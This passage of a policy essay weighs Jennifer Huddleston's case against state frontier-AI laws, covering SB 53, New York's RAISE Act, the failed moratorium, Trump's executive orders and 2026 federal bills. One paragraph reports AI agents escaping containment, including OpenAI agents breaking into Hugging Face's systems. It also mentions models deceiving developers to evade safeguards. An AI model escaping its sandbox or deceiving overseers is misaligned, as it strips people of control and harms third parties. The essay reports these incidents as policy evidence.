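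The amendments removed the ban on release. They replaced the $100 million spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, adopted frameworks and definitions much like those in SB 53, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, but it has no equivalent of California's whistleblower provisions. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call these differences minor but meaningful and give more weight to the laws' convergence.

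### Whether the laws conflict

A developer can comply with both laws by writing and publishing one framework. After an incident, it would have to notify two agencies and meet New York's shorter deadline. This adds paperwork, but neither state forbids anything the other requires, so the complaint that companies face contradictory rules is a weak objection to these two laws.

The argument is stronger when Illinois is included. Illinois's SB 315 follows the California and New York transparency rules but adds mandatory third-party audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Developers do not build a separate model for Illinois, so an audit there would examine much the same safety work that protects customers in the other forty-nine states. Illinois has in effect required a national audit, which California's legislature chose not to do.

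Other states could add more laws on frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But the IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found that only some bills, such as the one in Massachusetts, reproduced the shared text, while most added their own terms. California's and New York's laws converged because of a deal that one governor made, and other states are not obliged to do the same.

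If anything, convergence supports Huddleston's other complaint, that California ends up making policy for the whole country. New York's legislature passed its own law and then rewrote it to resemble California's. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report in favour of careful implementation, that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

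Still, neither law as it now stands seems likely to cause the most damaging result Huddleston predicts, which is a company withholding a product from the entire market. Publishing a safety framework is a small burden compared with losing access to California and New York, so a company that can meet the terms has little reason to leave. The companies' reactions also suggest this. According to the United States Studies Centre, Anthropic supported SB 53 early on, though it would have preferred a consistent federal approach, and OpenAI and Meta gave it soft support while warning about a patchwork of state laws. Industry lobby groups remained opposed.

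### A fixed line for a moving technology

Huddleston's objection to static rules applies most clearly to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods may also produce dangerous models that stay below it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models, while too narrow a definition misses dangerous ones.

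California's July 2025 draft allowed the attorney general to update the definition every year. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, starting in 2027, and the legislature has to enact them. Huddleston could reasonably cite this as an example of law lagging behind technology.

The rest of SB 53 is less rigid. The statute requires a company to have a safety framework but leaves most of the contents to the company, which can revise its tests as models improve without waiting for legislators. This flexibility also allows a company to write a weak framework and still comply. A law that specified the tests developers must run would be harder to evade but would go out of date much faster.

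New York's rule-making office is another way to keep a law current, though Huddleston would probably not like it. She would give agencies narrow powers, like those Congress granted over children's privacy online, rather than authority over a general-purpose technology. RAISE falls somewhere in between, because its office deals only with catastrophic risk but covers general-purpose models.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, shares this concern about agencies but not the opposition to state action. It publishes *Reason*, the magazine in which Huddleston described the Sacramento Effect. The foundation praised SB 53 for staying narrow. Its *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* recognises that New York's law also concentrates on the largest developers, but objects to the authority it gives the attorney general and state agencies at the legislature's expense. So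 a libertarian can judge a state AI law by how much power it creates and how many people it affects. Huddleston's main test is whether the subject crosses state lines, and no state law on frontier models could pass it, however modest.

### Start-ups on both sides of the threshold

Because of the revenue threshold, the argument about small firms largely does not apply to these laws, at least for direct costs. A start-up with $5 million in revenue does not need a safety framework in either state, even if it trains a very large model. In California it would still have to publish the basic report on such a model and report critical incidents, but few start-ups could afford the 10²⁶ operations needed to train one. Huddleston's example of a small business struggling with the privacy laws of many states has no close counterpart under these laws.

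Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, makes a better argument. It says the shared template may suit the largest developers but "should worry everyone else", because rules designed for the biggest models also affect the start-ups that build on them.

How much of the cost reaches such a start-up depends on what the law makes the developer do. The cost of writing a framework and reporting incidents is mostly fixed, and a company with over $500 million in revenue can spread it over many customers. Many of the large developers had also published safety policies voluntarily before SB 53. These duties probably affect prices too little for a start-up to notice. Audits would cost more, and a ban on release like the one in the June version of RAISE could have denied start-ups access to a model altogether. Engine's argument is therefore much stronger against duties that states might add than against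 those California has enacted.

Because SB 53 counts a model's original training as well as later fine-tuning, one could read it as treating a small start-up that adapts someone else's downloadable frontier model as a frontier developer. The start-up would have only the lighter duties and would not face the civil penalties, but it might need a lawyer to find that out, which is the kind of cost Huddleston has in mind.

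### How serious the risk is

The laws are justified only if advanced AI could plausibly cause a disaster. Huddleston (2026) took up that subject in a September Cato post, *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*. She accepts that there are risks to balance and argues that people have found "better solutions to the concerns" that let the technology progress "without shutting down innovation".

This argument is a reply to people who want to halt AI development, and it has little force against SB 53. The law's threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which would be terrible but far short of human extinction. Someone can find extinction far-fetched and still worry that a model will help an amateur make a pathogen or attack a hospital network. SB 53 also allows development to continue, since a developer may release any model once it has published its framework and its report.

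The best-known official case for such laws comes from the experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. In their final report, in June 2025, they wrote that evidence had grown since their March draft that models could help novices make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that developers could lose control of their models. The United States Studies Centre traces SB 53's transparency rules and whistleblower protections to the report's recommendations. However, much of the evidence came from developers' own tests, and a model's good answers about pathogens in a test do not show that an amateur could make one.

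LawAI (2026) reports that by late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents fall far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, but they make loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation, and they happened at companies with far more safety staff than most.

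The breach also raises doubts about how much companies would disclose under SB 53, which on this point looks too narrow rather than too burdensome. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards also counts, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that a break-in that injured nobody met neither test, and so not report it to the state.

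Huddleston usually proposes relying on generally applicable law instead. For example, breaking into another company's computers is already illegal, and victims can sue. This approach works tolerably well for a single breach, but less well for a disaster that costs more than the company responsible could pay, and it gives nobody outside the company any warning. Voluntary commitments can fill some of the gap, and frontier model governance in the United States rested largely on them before SB 53. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that these commitments are not enough to make AI companies decide in the public interest.

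SB 53 makes a small but important addition to those commitments. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise when a rival is about to release a better model. Under SB 53, the company must publish the change and explain it within a month, and an employee who sees it secretly breaking the promise can report the danger with legal protection. To show that the law is unnecessary, Huddleston would need to explain how existing law would reveal the same facts before anyone is hurt.

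## The federal rule she wants instead

In the late-2025 Cato Institute post, Huddleston sees the number of state AI bills (over 1,000) and laws (more than 160) as "a significant risk" to the light-touch approach she thinks made America a leader in the internet era.

On those figures, about five bills in six had not become law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected to a federal ban partly because few state AI laws were in effect and the thousands of proposed bills were far from certain to pass. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that many of the laws that did pass are narrow. The totals are therefore a poor measure of the burden on companies, since one audit requirement in Illinois probably costs a developer more than dozens of study commissions. Huddleston's argument is stronger on the trend, since no state had a law on frontier models before September 2025 and three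 have one now.

### Federal and state roles

In her September 2025 filing, Huddleston wrote that she wants Congress to use its power over interstate commerce to preempt "certain disruptive state level technology regulation". She added that a federal law should be "a ceiling not a floor", so that states could not exceed it. She was writing about data privacy, but her reason also applies to AI. Under a federal floor, a small firm would have to follow the federal law and check fifty states for stricter rules. She criticises the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill, because it would have blocked new state laws but left many burdensome ones in place.

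States could control their own purchases and policing, protect the data they collect, and update old laws that stand in the way of AI. Huddleston also mentions energy policy reforms, which could help AI companies without regulating AI. Her list leaves little room for new rules on what private companies do with AI.

Huddleston is wary of federal agencies too, and favours narrow powers for them, like those the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has over children's privacy online. She writes that the Department of Transportation should decide how existing rules apply to self-driving cars, but should not claim authority over chatbots just because they can give traffic information.

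This makes her remedy harder to carry out than it sounds. Congress would have to write detailed rules for a fast-moving technology itself, or leave much of the field without such rules once the state laws were gone. Huddleston would probably accept the second outcome, since she calls for a federal framework only "if regulation is necessary". Most defenders of state laws would not, and that difference explains much of the disagreement over preemption.

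### A local employer and a tool built elsewhere

Suppose the retailer in the earlier example, which uses an Ohio vendor's software to rank job applicants, is in Denver. The employer, the applicant and the job are all in Colorado, but the software and the computers that run it may be anywhere.

Colorado may require the retailer to tell applicants about the tool if the test is where someone uses it, but not if the test is whether the product crosses state lines. Nearly all software crosses state lines, so under the second test states could regulate almost no private use of AI. Huddleston's general argument points to the second test, but she also treats hiring as a "specific application", and she finds rules on those less troubling than rules on models.

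A more workable division would let states regulate how the employer uses the software, but not how the vendor builds it. The employer can tell applicants about the software without changing it, but requiring the vendor to retrain it would affect customers in other states. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, takes roughly this approach. It would preempt state laws on AI development and leave use and deployment to the states. A Cato Institute primer on the draft compares this to car regulation, where federal rules cover manufacturing and states regulate driving. Under the draft, Colorado could keep the retailer's duty to notify applicants, but the vendor's duty to document its training data might be preempted.

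The primer also raises the possibility that companies may adopt one state's rules everywhere even if states regulate only deployment, which fits Huddleston's account of California. That would trouble her, but it is a weak reason to stop Colorado from regulating how employers there treat Colorado applicants, because the vendor could offer the notice as a setting and switch it off in other states.

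### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025 Huddleston supported a much broader ban, a ten-year moratorium that the House had put into the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium covered state laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, according to *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (O'Donoghue, 2025).

The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, which Huddleston cites in her filing, explains that under the main exception, a state could keep a requirement that applied in the same way to non-AI systems doing a comparable job. So Colorado could probably have had a rule requiring employers to explain every rejection, but not one that covered only rejections in which AI played a part.

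Huddleston made her case in an essay of 12 June 2025, *Preventing the Patchwork Promotes Innovation*, and again in the filing, where she wrote that the moratorium would have given Congress time to debate AI policy "without risking a costly patchwork developing in the interim". She warned that letting fifty states regulate AI differently risked "a culture of compliance, not innovation".

Her point about timing is good, because companies and agencies adapt to a law once it is in force, and displacing it later means undoing that work. But in AI, ten years is a very long time for an interim measure. A ban would also have removed much of the pressure on Congress to act, since the companies most troubled by state laws would have had less reason to ask for a federal law.

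Support for the moratorium went beyond AI developers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* quotes a start-up group, the American Innovators Network, which called complying with many states' rules "a complete barrier to entry". It also quotes the National Retail Federation, whose members mostly use AI rather than build it. The federation wanted a pause but acknowledged that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI", which is an argument for letting those states continue.

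Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, tied the Senate version to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, wanted to protect state laws on recording artists and child sexual abuse material. *Reason* reported that the two agreed on a version that would have made $500 million in broadband funding conditional on states not enforcing AI laws for five years. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, still opposed it as federal overreach.

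The compromise did not last, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Schneier on Security reports that Blackburn led the effort to kill it and said that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because supporters had little reason to hold out once the deal had collapsed.

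### A ban without a federal rule

Critics' main objection was that the moratorium would have removed state rules without supplying federal ones. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, calls the moratorium unprecedented in substance and scope, but adds that deregulatory preemption is neither new nor inherently bad. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while also cutting federal regulation of them. Congress had concluded that competition would serve passengers better than regulation. The AI moratorium would have blocked state policy before Congress had settled on a federal one.

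Huddleston's own precedents are two early internet laws that, in the late-2025 post, she credits with preventing a patchwork of state laws. Section 230, passed in 1996, shields websites from most liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access or imposing special taxes on online commerce.

Section 230 set a federal rule on who is liable for online speech, so it is a good precedent for a preemptive statute but not for a moratorium. The tax act is a closer precedent for a moratorium, since it began as a temporary ban with no federal tax in its place. O'Donoghue disputes the comparison, and the two measures do differ greatly in breadth. The tax act covered a few kinds of tax, while the moratorium would have reached most state law written for AI. A moratorium meant as a pause also risks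 becoming permanent, as the tax act's three-year ban did in 2016 after Congress had repeatedly extended it.

A constitutional problem remains, because Congress can regulate private conduct and override state laws that conflict with its rules, but it cannot order states not to legislate. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the moratorium was "not a close case" under that decision, because its text regulated no private conduct and no federal framework supported it. Huddleston writes that AI policy is "constitutionally handled at a federal level", but Congress's power over interstate commerce does not answer this objection.

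The constitutional objection was weaker against Cruz and Blackburn's version, since a state could have refused the money and kept its laws. To ban state AI laws outright, Congress would need to give companies a federal right or set rules for them, as it did in Section 230. The objection therefore favors the kind of statute Huddleston says she wants in the long run over the stopgap she supported.

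### Why she prefers a statute to an order

After the Senate vote, the White House tried to act without Congress. Huddleston wrote in a late-2025 post that Trump was unlikely to issue the draft executive order then circulating. She preferred legislation because Congress could tailor it and it would last. A later president could quickly revoke an order, and state laws would remain in force unless courts ruled against them.

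Huddleston saw little harm in parts of the draft executive order. The Justice Department could already sue states, so telling it to consider lawsuits changed only its priorities. Her main worry was the draft's instruction to the FTC chair. According to Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, the chair was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that when a state requires a model to change an accurate answer, it forces the developer to deceive customers. Huddleston replied that even if such state laws threaten free speech, federal rulings on what is true would threaten it too.

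She also objected to the conditions on broadband money. Inside Global Tech's *White House Drafts Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025) notes that the draft order directed the Commerce Secretary to withhold certain funds from states with disfavoured AI laws, much as the rejected moratorium would have done. Huddleston wrote that creating "legislation" by executive order was a concern "regardless of the administration".

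Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025 with both provisions intact. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* lists the FTC statement, the condition on funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme, and a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models. According to another Institute for Law and AI commentary, the FTC section was presumably aimed at Colorado's law, among others. The agency later questioned Colorado's replacement for that law in its July 2026 proposal.

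Huddleston's response to the signed order was milder than her criticism of the draft. In the Cato Institute post, which is probably hers, she calls the order "a positive step" because it treats AI as an interstate matter. She repeats that a president could revoke it and mentions "uncertainties and concerns" about the FTC. She doesn't mention the broadband condition, a notable omission because Trump had imposed by order something close to what the Senate had refused to pass.

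She also hoped the order would revive the Commerce Clause as a limit on state technology laws. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that the order conflicts with how the doctrine has developed. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), for instance, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farms in other states. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, but it cannot change the precedents that judges apply.

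Huddleston thinks that lasting preemption has to come from Congress, which puts her close to some of her opponents on the limits of executive power. EPIC, the privacy group that wants stronger rules in Colorado, has contested every federal preemption move since the December order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

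### Congress in 2026

The December order also directed officials to draft a legislative proposal, and the White House released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on 20 March 2026. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". This is close to Huddleston's position, though she does not appear to have commented on the framework. Competing proposals already existed, including a sweeping bill from Blackburn that Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* describes as an alternative approach.

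The first serious bipartisan attempt came on 4 June, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her, according to a third Institute for Law and AI commentary.

Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework*, welcomed the draft five days later "regardless of its specifics", as a sign that Congress accepted its role. She contrasted it with "impermanent White House executive orders". Trump gave her point fresh support in the week of the draft's release by signing another order, which Zweifel-Keegan notes signalled a turn towards oversight of the most powerful models. Huddleston also restated four principles from 2023: checking whether existing rules already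 cover a problem, preventing a patchwork, teaching people about AI, and putting safeguards on the government's own use of it.

The draft would test how much federal regulation she would accept in exchange for preemption. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and reports, much as in California. They would also have to pay for audits twice a year, which neither California nor New York requires. A federal centre would license the auditors and write their rules. In late 2025 Huddleston warned against preempting the states while giving "greater unchecked authority" to federal agencies. The Cato primer raises a similar concern that the licences could let the industry capture its regulator, but argues that private auditors would be more independent of government than officials.

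According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the preemption would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. This undercuts Huddleston's main reason for preferring a statute, that it would last. But it helps with her complaint about static rules, since Congress would have to revisit the law. She has not explained how she would weigh permanence against flexibility.

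Eight days after the draft's release, the federal government used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, even inside the United States. According to the primer, the company found the directive so complex that it suspended the models for all customers. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Huddleston expects this kind of disruption from a strict state, but preempting state laws would not have prevented it here. The primer cites the episode as a reason for clear federal rules set in advance, which is a better argument for a statute than any cost estimate in Huddleston's filing.

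Meanwhile, states kept legislating. Illinois's legislature passed its frontier-model law shortly before the June draft appeared. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a 2 December panel where a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and EPIC's Alan Butler were still debating preemption.

Huddleston's Cato colleague Juan Londoño has taken up the argument in Congress's later debates. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Londoño (2026) wrote that a federal law must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November elections, Londoño (2026) conceded that members of the new Congress had an appetite for heavy-handed regulation. He expects the threat of a presidential veto to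 push them towards lighter rules. That threat could also give supporters of preemption bargaining power.

So far the bargaining has gone against supporters of preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws. Trahan backed preemption in June, but her revised bill doesn't include it. Under any of the three, developers would have to satisfy the new federal regulator and also meet any stricter rules in California, New York or Illinois.
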